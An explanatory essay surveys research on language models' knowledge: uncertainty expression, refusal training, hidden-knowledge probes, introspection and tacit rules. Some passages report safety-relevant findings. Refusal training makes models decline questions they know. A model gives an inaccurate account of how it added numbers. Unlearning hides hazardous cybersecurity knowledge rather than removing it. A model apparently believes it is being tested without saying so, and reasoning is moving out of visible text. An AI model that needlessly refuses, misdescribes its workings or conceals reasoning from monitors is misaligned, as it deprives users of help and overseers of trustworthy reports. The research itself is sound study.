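A language model is not limited to a fixed list of classes, and it can write that it does not know. But "I don't know" is informative only if the model writes it more often when it lacks the answer. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a test of this on GPT-2, a small English model from 2019, and on small Japanese models, none of them trained on people's ratings. The models expressed no more uncertainty on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. How often they expressed it depended on the style of their training text, and the Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia, hardly ever did. The paper concludes that learning to predict text does not teach a model to express uncertainty when it lacks the answer, but results from a few small models cannot establish that. They do show that a model can write expressions of doubt that do not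 reflect its own ignorance.

Researchers who apply the four-way grid to language models use the same labels but define them differently. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) count a question as a known unknown if it has no definitive answer, such as how many planets there are in the universe. They collected 6,884 questions, about half of which were known unknowns, including questions about the future and questions with false assumptions. Because this definition sorts questions by what humanity knows, a model could do well on the test and still be unable to identify which ordinary facts it lacks.

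The test may also be easier than it looks. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that the words in a question are enough to separate the two halves of this dataset with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A question that contains the phrase "in 10 years" is probably unanswerable, and a model can learn that without using its own knowledge.

Their example of an unknown known is how to tell the stomach to digest. This is a doubtful case of knowledge, since the stomach digests whether or not anyone knows how to tell it to.

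*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, looks instead at what a particular model can produce. It treats a piece of knowledge as a set of questions that all ask for the same fact in different words. Let q be one phrasing, a the right answer, and ε a threshold. The model gets the fact right under that phrasing if

P(a | q) > ε,

that is, if it gives the right answer a probability above the threshold. The fact is a known known if this holds for every phrasing that the researchers try. It is an unknown known if some of those phrasings fail but some suitable phrasing works. So if a model names a country's capital when someone asks directly, but gets it wrong when the question comes with irrelevant details, the capital is an unknown known.

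The survey classes everything else as known unknowns, including both facts the model can't produce under any phrasing of the question and things no human knows. It leaves unknown unknowns undefined. These definitions don't depend on whether the model is aware of what it lacks. If a model confidently invented a date, the correct date would count as a known unknown, although most people would call this a textbook unknown unknown.

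*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses refusals to judge whether a model is aware of what it knows. An unknown known is then a question that the model can answer but declines to. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to models that answer questions about images.

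| Grid | Known unknown | Unknown known | Unknown unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | A class with examples labeled only as "none of these" | A class with a description but no examples | A class with neither |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | A question with no definitive answer | Something people do without being aware of how | Gravity, before anyone had discovered how it works |
| *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* | A fact that no phrasing draws from the model, or that no human knows | A fact that the model gives only under some phrasings | Undefined |
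| Cheng and colleagues, Song and colleagues | A question that the model cannot answer and declines | A question that the model can answer but declines | A question that the model answers wrongly |

If a model states a fact only under certain phrasings, a user can often recover it by rewording the question, but getting a model to state a fact it withholds may require different training. Neither case is clearly an unknown known in the original sense. A person who declines to answer may be well aware that they know the answer, and a model's refusal may reflect only caution learned in training.

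### One hundred questions

Cheng and colleagues report enough detail to fill in all four cells. They gave trivia questions to Llama-2-7b-chat, a text-only model that Meta released in 2023, and sampled ten answers to each. They counted a question as known only if all ten were right. Out of every 100 questions, the model knew 45 by this standard and did not know 55. They then trained it on other questions sorted in the same way, using its own correct answers to the known ones and a stock refusal for the rest. After this training, 100 test questions came out as follows:

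- 29 correct answers (known knowns)
- 46 refusals of questions that it did not know (known unknowns)
- 19 refusals of questions that it did know (unknown knowns)
- 6 false answers (unknown unknowns)

Before the training, the model hardly ever declined to answer. If we assume for simplicity that it would have answered all 100 questions and got only the 45 known ones right, the training cut false answers from 55 to 6 but cut correct answers from 45 to 29. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and a false answer −c, the model scores 45 − 55c before training and 29 − 6c afterwards. The training raises the score if c is more than 16/49, or about a third. In practice the untrained model would also have got some of the other 55 right, so the true break-even value of c is higher.

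The researchers counted every correct answer as a known known, even if the model supposedly did not know the answer to that question. This happened at least three times, because the model refused 19 of the 45 questions it knew, which leaves 26, but it gave 29 correct answers.

Another kind of training loses fewer correct answers. It shows the model pairs of responses and teaches it which to prefer, such as a correct answer over a refusal when the model knows the answer. With one such method, Cheng and colleagues got 39 correct answers and 39 justified refusals per 100 questions, which is about ten more correct answers and about eight fewer justified refusals than with the previous kind of training.

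Song and colleagues found a similar trade-off with questions about photographs, using a dataset where the model had the knowledge to answer 60 of every 100 questions. Training on examples of refusals raised justified refusals from 2 to 33 per 100 questions, but correct answers fell from 46 to 34. Training with one preference method kept correct answers at 46 but raised justified refusals only to 14. The trade-off therefore appears across different models, subjects and training methods, although better methods reduce it.

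### Shared ignorance

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent measurement in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They drew 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five open models about each one in both Arabic and English, sampling eight answers each time. They called a fact known if at least 75 percent of the answers were right, weak if at least 25 percent were, and unknown otherwise. Depending on the model and language, between 67 and 93 percent of the facts were unknown.

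At least two of the models seldom abstained when they lacked the answer. Asked in Arabic, Google's Gemma-4-12B answered 8.5 percent of the questions correctly and 90.3 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 1.1 percent. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120B, at its highest reasoning setting, got 23.8 percent right and 73.6 percent wrong, and abstained on 2.6 percent. At its lowest setting, which used about one-eighteenth as much reasoning, it got 17.9 percent right. More reasoning helps little if the model never learned the fact. These are open models tested on deliberately obscure questions, so the rates don't apply to the leading commercial models or to everyday use. But they show that a capable model may rarely abstain even when it can't answer most of the questions correctly.

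Aijaz and colleagues also compared different models' sets of known and unknown facts. They measured overlap as the number of facts in both models' sets divided by the number in at least one. Between models from different families, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts but only 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. The unknown facts probably overlap so much because developers all draw on much the same web text, so their models all lack facts that are hardly mentioned there. Which facts a model retains from a few scattered mentions may depend more on chance.

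However, much of this difference arises because the models have far more unknown facts than known ones. If two models each know 10 facts out of 100, chosen independently at random, then on average they share 1 of the 19 facts that at least one of them knows, an overlap of about 0.05. They also share 81 of the 99 facts that at least one of them doesn't know, an overlap of about 0.82. Aijaz and colleagues compared the real models' overlaps with chance and found that the overlap in ignorance was only 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce, while the overlap in knowledge was 5 to 12 times chance.

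Knowing where one model is ignorant can still be useful, because when one model did not know a fact, another from a different family also did not know it 76 to 99 percent of the time. An earlier result seems to conflict with this. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on refusals based on what a different model, Baichuan2, did not know, Llama answered only 9 of every 100 questions correctly and withheld answers to 36 that it knew. But Llama knew nearly half of the trivia questions, so another model's gaps were a poor guide to its own. The training data based on Baichuan2 also contained more refusals, which by itself would have made Llama more cautious.

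### What the grid adds to a probability, and what it hides

Many researchers would rather have calibrated probabilities than the four categories. A model is calibrated if 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes how developers choose a confidence threshold below which the model abstains. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors and fewer answers.

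With a calibrated probability p, the user can set the threshold for answering to suit the stakes. Under the scoring rule above, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, so the model should answer whenever p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a false answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, the threshold is 50 percent. If it loses nine times as many, the threshold is 90 percent. The grid loses this information because it puts a fact that barely counts as known in the same cell as one that the model never gets wrong.

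The same model's answer to a question can also fall into different cells depending on the threshold researchers choose. If a model answers a question correctly seven times out of ten, Song and colleagues would call the question known, because they require 70 percent. Cheng and colleagues would call it unknown, because they require all ten answers to be correct, and Aijaz and colleagues would call it weak under their cutoffs.

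A stricter threshold for counting a question as known can make a model look more honest. Cheng and colleagues count both correct answers and justified refusals in a "truthful" rate, which rose as they made the threshold stricter. Some of that rise may be real improvement, but more refusals also count as justified under a stricter threshold. If no question counted as known, a model that refused every question would score 100 percent.

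A prompt's instructions, examples and language also affect which cell a question falls into. When Song and colleagues told their untrained model to admit ignorance and showed it two examples, justified refusals rose from 2 to 12 per 100 questions, though its knowledge had not changed. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B hedged on 51.5 percent of the facts it did not know when they asked in Arabic, but on only 5 percent when they asked in English. This gap more likely reflects different hedging habits learned in the two languages than a tenfold difference in the model's awareness of its ignorance.

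Still, the grid is useful for separating false answers from needless refusals, which a single accuracy figure combines because both lower the number of correct answers. A developer who tracks only one of these failures can easily make the other worse.

A well-calibrated classifier can still have unknown unknowns, because calibration is a property of averages. A classifier that is right about 99 percent of the animals it labels with 99 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated at that level, even if the remaining 1 percent consists of every white dog it is shown. Its scores correctly imply that some of its confident answers are wrong, but they don't identify white dogs as the problem. Ruggieri and Pugnana make a related distinction between rejecting an input because it is ambiguous and rejecting it because it is novel. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog is ambiguous, and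 a clearer photograph would help. A toaster is novel to a classifier that has only animal labels, and recognizing it would require another label. A classifier that reports only the probability of "cat" may give both images the same score.

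## Do language models know things they cannot say?

Researchers who apply the four-way grid to language models judge what a model knows by its answers. This method misses any knowledge that never appears in an answer. It can also credit a model with knowing a fact when the model has only memorized a sentence, because both can produce the same answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look inside the model, and they need some idea of what knowledge would look like there.

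### A rule that nobody wrote into the system

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed an account of tacit knowledge in 1990, when neural networks were small. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains his account and applies it to language models.

Davies places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A rule-based program has explicit knowledge if it contains the statement "Paris is the capital of France" and retrieves it whenever a question calls for it. A programmer can find that statement in the code or the database. By contrast, a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to "pointed ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat." Its answers alone don't show which rule it follows, if it follows either. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised this problem against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers are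 guided by rules of grammar they cannot state.

On Davies's account, a system tacitly knows a rule if nothing in it spells the rule out, but a single internal mechanism helps to produce all the responses that the rule covers. Budding illustrates this with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin." To know tacitly that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the network has to meet three constraints:

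- **Semantic description:** its inputs and outputs stand for things, as sentences about the tower and names of cities do.
- **Causal systematicity:** one mechanism contributes to every answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, however the question is worded, and another does the same for the Brandenburg Gate.
- **Syntactic structure:** all the inputs about the Eiffel Tower share a physical property, such as a pattern of activations, that sets off the right mechanism. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

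Causal systematicity is the main constraint, and it answers Quine's objection. Suppose two networks give identical answers about the tower, one through a shared mechanism and the other from a memorized list of sentences. An experimenter can tell them apart because altering the shared mechanism changes every answer at once, while altering one entry in the list changes only one answer.

Davies thought that neural networks could not meet these constraints. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with the context, so "coffee" has a different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee." If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that they activate the same mechanism.

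Budding replies that the account doesn't require inputs to share an identical property. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this similarity is enough to steer them toward the same mechanism. She could have conceded less to Davies, because the first step in most current models gives the word piece "coffee" the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, and only later layers adjust it to the context. Inputs that contain the same word therefore do share a property, as Davies required. Only inputs that share a meaning but no word, such as "doctor" and "physician," need Budding's looser condition. But a network can treat two similar inputs quite differently, so experiments are needed to determine whether a model has a common mechanism.

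### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Budding's main evidence is an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first looked for where a language model retrieves a fact. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its activations so that it no longer predicted "Paris." Then they restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Activations in the middle layers mattered most. Finally, they changed the model's weights in one of those layers so that the tower's name would call up "Rome."

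After an edit of this kind, the model usually also gave the new answer to reworded prompts, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. Davies's account predicts this pattern for a shared mechanism, although there were exceptions to both results.

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other layers worked about as well as edits in the layers that Meng's method had picked out. This weakens the evidence about how the model held the fact before the edit, because a strong enough signal for "Rome" may override whatever produced "Paris," wherever it was. The experiment shows that one change can control many related answers, but it doesn't prove that one mechanism controlled them before the change.

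The original mechanism may also be spread across many neurons, the individual units of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that models implement facts this way. This is compatible with Davies's account, because a group of neurons can be a common cause if the same group acts whenever the tower comes up.

Even if Budding is right, she hasn't shown that a model knows things it cannot say. Davies calls knowledge tacit when the system doesn't represent it explicitly. A model that tacitly knows in this sense where the Eiffel Tower is can still answer "Paris" when asked. Budding also leaves open whether such a state counts as knowledge in any stronger sense, because it may involve neither beliefs nor concepts.

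### Right answers that never come out

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call hidden knowledge, facts that a model has but does not give. They asked three text-only models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, roughly 1,700 questions each about who is married to whom, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade.

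Their definition of knowledge does not rest on any single answer. For each question, they form every possible pair of one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. A scoring method gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

A model has full knowledge of a fact if K is 1, which means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

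Three of the scoring methods use only the probabilities that the model outputs: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model will label the answer correct when asked to check it. The fourth method uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Here, the probe estimates whether a candidate answer is right from the model's activations as it processes the question and answer together. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers clearly better than any of the other three methods.

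One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma's output favored BMW. The researchers show six candidate answers, two of them right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong, which makes eight pairs:

| Scoring method | Highest-scoring answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
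| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of labeling the answer correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe did better than the best of the other methods for every model and every type of question, by 40 percent on average. This is a relative figure, so a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40 percent. The average gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama, and the researchers don't know why the models differ.

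They also drew 1,000 answers to each question. For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list of candidates. In 9 percent of all questions, or about one in six of those with only wrong samples, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The share of all questions was still 7.2 percent under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1 percent.

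This knowledge is hard to use. The models' standard answers were right 21.2 percent of the time on average. Picking the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this only to 23.7 percent. Accuracy rose to 32.0 percent when the researchers added the right answers that the models had missed, but that requires knowing the right answers in advance.

Gekhman and colleagues compare the models to people who have a word on the tip of their tongue. But such people usually recognize the right word when they hear it. Gemma could not do this reliably, since it rated "BMW Group" as highly as "Volvo Buses" when asked to check them.

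### Does the probe supply the knowledge?

A probe is itself trained, so it might add knowledge that the model lacks. For example, a probe that had memorized the spouse of everyone in the test could score perfectly even if the activations contained only the two names.

Gekhman and colleagues made sure that their probe could not have learned the tested facts from its own training. The probe is linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it has little room to store facts. They trained it on 2,000 questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also removed training questions about people who were answers in the test, because the probe could otherwise have learned a marriage from the question about the other spouse.

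The probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. The right answers in its training data were the ones the model gave by default, so it might have learned to prefer answers that the model finds probable. But that would have put the never-sampled answers at the bottom of the ranking, and the probe put many of them at the top. Other shortcuts are harder to exclude. A probe that has learned that companies, not engines, make vehicles will reject "BMW engines" without any knowledge of buses. Training the same kind of probe on a model that has never encountered the facts would show how much of the probe's accuracy could come from such shortcuts.

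The comparison with the model's output is also uneven, because the probe learned from 2,000 labeled examples and the other methods had none. Strictly, the definition requires the probe to beat every possible method that uses the output, but the researchers tried three. Asking Llama to check answers as well as produce them made its gap considerably smaller, so another way of asking might shrink it further.

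A perfect ranking also does not require much confidence. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being right. We would hesitate to say that a person knows an answer if they think it is probably wrong, even if they think every alternative is even less likely.

Information that a probe finds in a model's activations may not be the model's own knowledge. A blood test can reveal an infection that the patient does not know about, and a model's activations can likewise contain information that the model does not use. Davies's account suggests looking for evidence that the information affects what the model does. The probe's rankings alone do not provide this kind of evidence, but Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier work that does, in which researchers altered a model's activations and it then correctly answered questions it had previously got wrong.

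The models therefore probably contain usable traces of many facts they fail to output, but the 40 percent figure is still an uncertain measure of how much they know.

Some knowledge becomes hidden when developers try to remove it. They can train a model to "unlearn" hazardous material so that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

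### Asking a model about its own grammar

Naming the maker of a bus takes only two words, even if a model fails to do it. Grammar is different because a model can follow a rule in every sentence without ever stating it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models use the same knowledge to answer questions about grammar and to produce sentences.

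They gave 21 open models about a thousand pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair were nearly identical, but only one was grammatical. The researchers measured each model's preference in two ways. The first was to compare the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences, by calculating

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

which is positive if the model is more likely to produce the first sentence. The second was to ask the model directly, with questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

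The models did well by both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was about 0.25. If each measure picked the wrong sentence in 10 pairs out of 100 and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82 pairs, with both right on 81 and both wrong on 1. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on 86 or 87 pairs, and only about 3 of each measure's 10 errors would be on the same pairs.

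A model's answers about grammar can agree only weakly with its sentence probabilities even if it has access to its own grammar, because those probabilities also depend on other things, such as how common the words are. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore looked for a sign of privileged access. If a model uses its own grammar to answer a question, its answers should predict its own sentence probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as a copy that started training from different random settings. The study found that a model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but had no further advantage in predicting the model's own.

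They got the same result when they asked models which of two words better continued a text. This held even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no correct answer that could make all the models agree. They acknowledge that larger commercial models might still show privileged access.

A model may do well on questions about grammar because people have written so much about grammar. It would then have two bodies of knowledge, one learned from explanations and the other from the patterns of ordinary sentences. When it states a correct rule, it may be repeating a grammar book, much as a language student can recite a rule she does not yet follow in conversation. So stating a rule correctly does not show that the model is describing the knowledge it uses to form its own sentences.

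*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) shows this more directly, because Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

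The training text contains many explanations of carrying the 1, but probably none of the method the model developed for addition. That method is tacit in the ordinary sense, like the skill of Polanyi's cyclist, who rides well with an entirely wrong idea of how he balances.

### What models can report about themselves

Some of what models write about themselves is plainly imitation. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini's description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done.

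Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. By this standard, they accept a case in which Gemini correctly estimated that it was running at a low "temperature," a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Gemini's stated reason was that its recent responses had been consistent. However, anyone who read those responses could have made the same inference.

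Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, excludes such cases by requiring that the report not depend on what the model has already written. His experiments at Anthropic work by planting a state in the model that nothing in the text reveals:

1. Record the model's activations while it processes text in capital letters, and subtract its activations for a similar text without them. The difference represents the concept "all caps."
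2. Tell the model that someone may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the difference to its activations in some trials and not in others.

In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed to relate to loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its answer, before the injection could have affected any words it could have inferred this from. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time.

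In another experiment, which did not ask the model about its thoughts, Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" as the model's answer to a question. In the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations just before that answer, the model described the word as intentional. This suggests that the model checks its earlier activations when judging whether it meant to write something.

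Critics have suggested that injections simply make a model more inclined to answer yes. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a test where that inclination would not help. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, and the model had to name the place or answer "none." Three open models named the right place 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten. The researchers had selected concepts that the models located well in earlier trials, so the rates would be lower for concepts in general. All three models also sometimes named a place when nothing had been injected.

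This ability does not seem to come from predicting text. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma3-27B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, the model reported an injected thought in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there had been one. Afterwards, it made fewer such reports, but none were false. They also tested another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, at several stages of training. It first distinguished trials with an injected thought from those without one after developers had trained it on pairs of better and worse responses.

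The same training also seems to discourage models from reporting what they detect. Developers often teach assistants to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. So a model's apparent inability to report its own state may be partly trained reluctance.

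In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report evidence of a broader ability. They asked models to predict their own behavior without reasoning in writing first, for example by naming the fifth word of the response they would give to a prompt. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. This seems to contradict the grammar study, but the other models were not near twins. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict its own behavior best without any privileged access. The grammar study compared near twins to try to rule out this explanation.

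The injection experiments are easier to reconcile with the grammar study because they concern a different kind of self-knowledge. An injected concept is a temporary state, whereas a rule of grammar or a method of addition is a lasting feature of how the model works. Similarly, a cyclist can tell you that she just thought of bread, but she can't explain how she keeps her balance.

### Turning activations into sentences

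If a model cannot report its own states reliably, another system may be able to report them for it. A probe can do this for one question at a time, such as whether an answer is right, but someone has to think of the question first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of a set of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the first learns to include the important information that the second needs.

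The researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some of its descriptions portrayed Claude as believing it was being tested, even though Claude had written nothing of the kind. The researchers checked such findings by other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. The worry about probes is also stronger here, because a linear probe can hold little knowledge of its own, while the copy that writes the descriptions is a complete language model and could fill gaps with plausible guesses.

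In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's thinking may now happen without appearing in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. He thinks this trend makes it more urgent for Anthropic to improve, test and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

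These tools could reveal some hidden states to people, even if the model never reports them. But they describe what a model represents at a given moment, not the rule behind it. The activations during an addition might show a rough estimate of 90 and a final digit of 5, but a researcher would still have to study many additions to work out how the model combines them.

### Are the valuable abilities the inexplicable ones?

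Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that this work can never be finished, and that the part it will always miss is the part that makes language models valuable. His main argument compares them with expert systems, which programmers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules:

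1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of rules that people can read would describe what the model does with every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. But history shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So no set of readable rules covers everything that a language model can do.

He concludes that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot fully capture, because expert systems already had the rest and proved inadequate.

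The argument uses "expert system" to mean any set of readable rules in step 3, but only the systems that people actually built in step 4. The weakness of those systems shows only that specialists and programmers did not manage to write down enough. A readable set of rules that nobody has found yet could still be strong. Step 1 supposes that some set of rules matches the language model on every input. That set would be an expert system as strong as the language model, so step 4 would be false of it.

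The answer also depends on what "readable" means. A language model runs on a digital computer, which carries out a finite list of instructions such as "multiply these two numbers." Anyone can read each instruction, and the whole list describes the model's behavior completely. But the list is far too long for anyone to understand the model by reading it, and that may be why it doesn't count as an explanation.

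But Cheng holds that tacit knowledge is impossible to write down because its variables depend on one another continuously, not because there is too much of it. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose best cut at each moment depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the force he has just applied, all of which affect one another. However, mathematicians routinely describe variables like these. The rule for balancing a bicycle, r ∼ v²/α, relates speed, tilt and steering in a single line. A full description of Cook Ding's cutting would be much longer, but that does not make it impossible to write.

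Cheng also argues that no system could explain a language model. He says that Gödel's incompleteness theorem stops a model from fully describing itself. But the theorem is about what formal systems can prove, and it does not prevent a system from containing a complete description of itself. Programmers have written many short programs that print their own code. Cheng adds that if a larger system explained the model, someone would then have to explain the larger system. But the larger system's explanation could be sound even if nobody could explain that system, just as a doctor can explain how a kidney works even if nobody can explain how the doctor's brain works.

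It is still unclear how much of a language model people can explain. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. But understanding individual neurons is still a long way from predicting what a whole model will do. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but Lindsey reports that it now puts more of its effort into work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Cheng may be right that nobody will ever have a complete explanation of a language model.

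Even so, his conclusion about value would not follow. Even if no explanation covers everything a model does, there can be good explanations of many of the valuable things it does. The addition study partly explains one useful ability, and the method it found is one a programmer probably wouldn't have written down. The unexplained part of a model also includes more than its valuable abilities. Whatever makes a model invent a date or name the wrong manufacturer for a bus may be just as hard to put into rules.

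## How can text carry knowledge that its writers never stated?

Claude 3.5 Haiku could learn its own method of addition from text that probably never described it, because what people write depends on things they know and never think of saying, as well as on what they choose to tell readers.

Suppose someone writes, "I forgot my umbrella and had to change my shirt when I got to work." The writer doesn't say that it rained or that rain makes clothes wet, but hardly anyone would write this sentence if rain left clothes dry. A program predicting what comes after "I forgot my umbrella and had to change my" will do better if its parameters somehow reflect the fact that rain makes clothes wet.

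We can state the condition more exactly. Let H be some fact that nobody mentions. A body of text is evidence for H if people would have been more likely to write it if H were true than if H were false:

P(text | H) / P(text | not H) > 1

If the ratio is exactly 1, neither a person nor a machine can learn anything about H from the text. The ratio can be far above 1 even if no writer states H or is aware of knowing it, because H only has to affect what people write.

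### An enormous turquoise balloon

Take the unnoticed rule that makes English speakers write "big red balloon" rather than "red big balloon." Imagine a program that counts how often each order occurs in a small collection of text. These counts are invented:

| Pair of adjectives | Size first | Color first |
|---|---|---|
| big, red | 40 | 1 |
| small, green | 25 | 0 |
| huge, black | 33 | 1 |
| enormous, turquoise | 0 | 0 |

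A program that looks only at pairs has to guess about the last one. It can do better by using the rest of the text:

1. "Enormous" turns up in the same surroundings as "huge" and "big," such as "the bill was ___" and "a ___ amount of money."
2. "Turquoise" turns up in the same surroundings as "red" and "green," such as "she painted the door ___."
3. Words like "huge" come before words like "green" in 98 of the 100 cases counted.
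4. So the program should expect "enormous turquoise balloon," although it has never met the two words together.

The program can sort size words from color words by the words around them, without being told what size and color are. A language model doesn't need a list of classes either. It gives similar words similar lists of numbers, so what it learns from "huge black dog" partly carries over to "enormous turquoise balloon."

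*Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind on Pythia, a family of text-only models whose training text is public. The researchers took 9,396 English sentences with two adjectives before a noun, swapped the adjectives, and compared the probabilities each model gave the two versions. Given the earlier part of the sentence, the smallest model gave the writer's order the higher probability 85.0 percent of the time, and the largest did so 91.7 percent of the time.

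Much of this could be memorization. Looking up which order of the two adjectives is more common in the training text gives the right answer 86.8 percent of the time. The researchers therefore tested models from early stages of training on pairs that had not yet appeared in their training text in either order. At best, the models got about 85 percent of these right. Their accuracy on unseen pairs fell later in training, probably because the pairs still unseen by then were unusual.

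So the models extend the pattern to adjective pairs that were not in their training text. It is less clear whether they could learn the order if that text never had two adjectives in a row. Jumelet and colleagues suggest testing this by removing all such phrases from the training text, but they did not run the test.

The rule about size and color is also just a small part of what speakers know. Linguists have been proposing theories of adjective order since the nineteenth century, and corpus studies keep finding counterexamples. One theory is that the more subjective adjective comes first, which gives the right order for 69.3 percent of the sentences in this study. Context can also reverse the usual order. You might ask for the "wooden large box" if someone has just offered you a plastic one. The models therefore follow a pattern that nobody has fully stated, even though they are unreliable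 when asked about their own grammar.

### Three towns on a road

Alder, Birch and Cedar are three imaginary towns along a straight road. The local newspapers mention Alder and Birch together 80 times, Birch and Cedar together 80 times, and Alder and Cedar together 20 times. No article gives the order of the towns.

Neighboring towns share bus routes, fire crews and football rivalries, so let us assume that newspapers mention two towns together more often the closer they are. Alder and Cedar must then be the farthest apart, so they are the two ends and Birch is in the middle.

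With a stronger assumption, we can also estimate distances. Suppose that joint mentions fall with the square of the distance, so that the distance is proportional to 1/√(mentions). The distance from Alder to Cedar, divided by the distance from Alder to Birch, is then

√(80/20) = 2.

This puts Birch exactly halfway between Alder and Cedar. If joint mentions were instead inversely proportional to plain distance, Cedar would be four times as far from Alder as Birch is. No map could show this, because the trip from Alder to Cedar through Birch would be shorter than the straight line. The counts are therefore also a check on the assumption.

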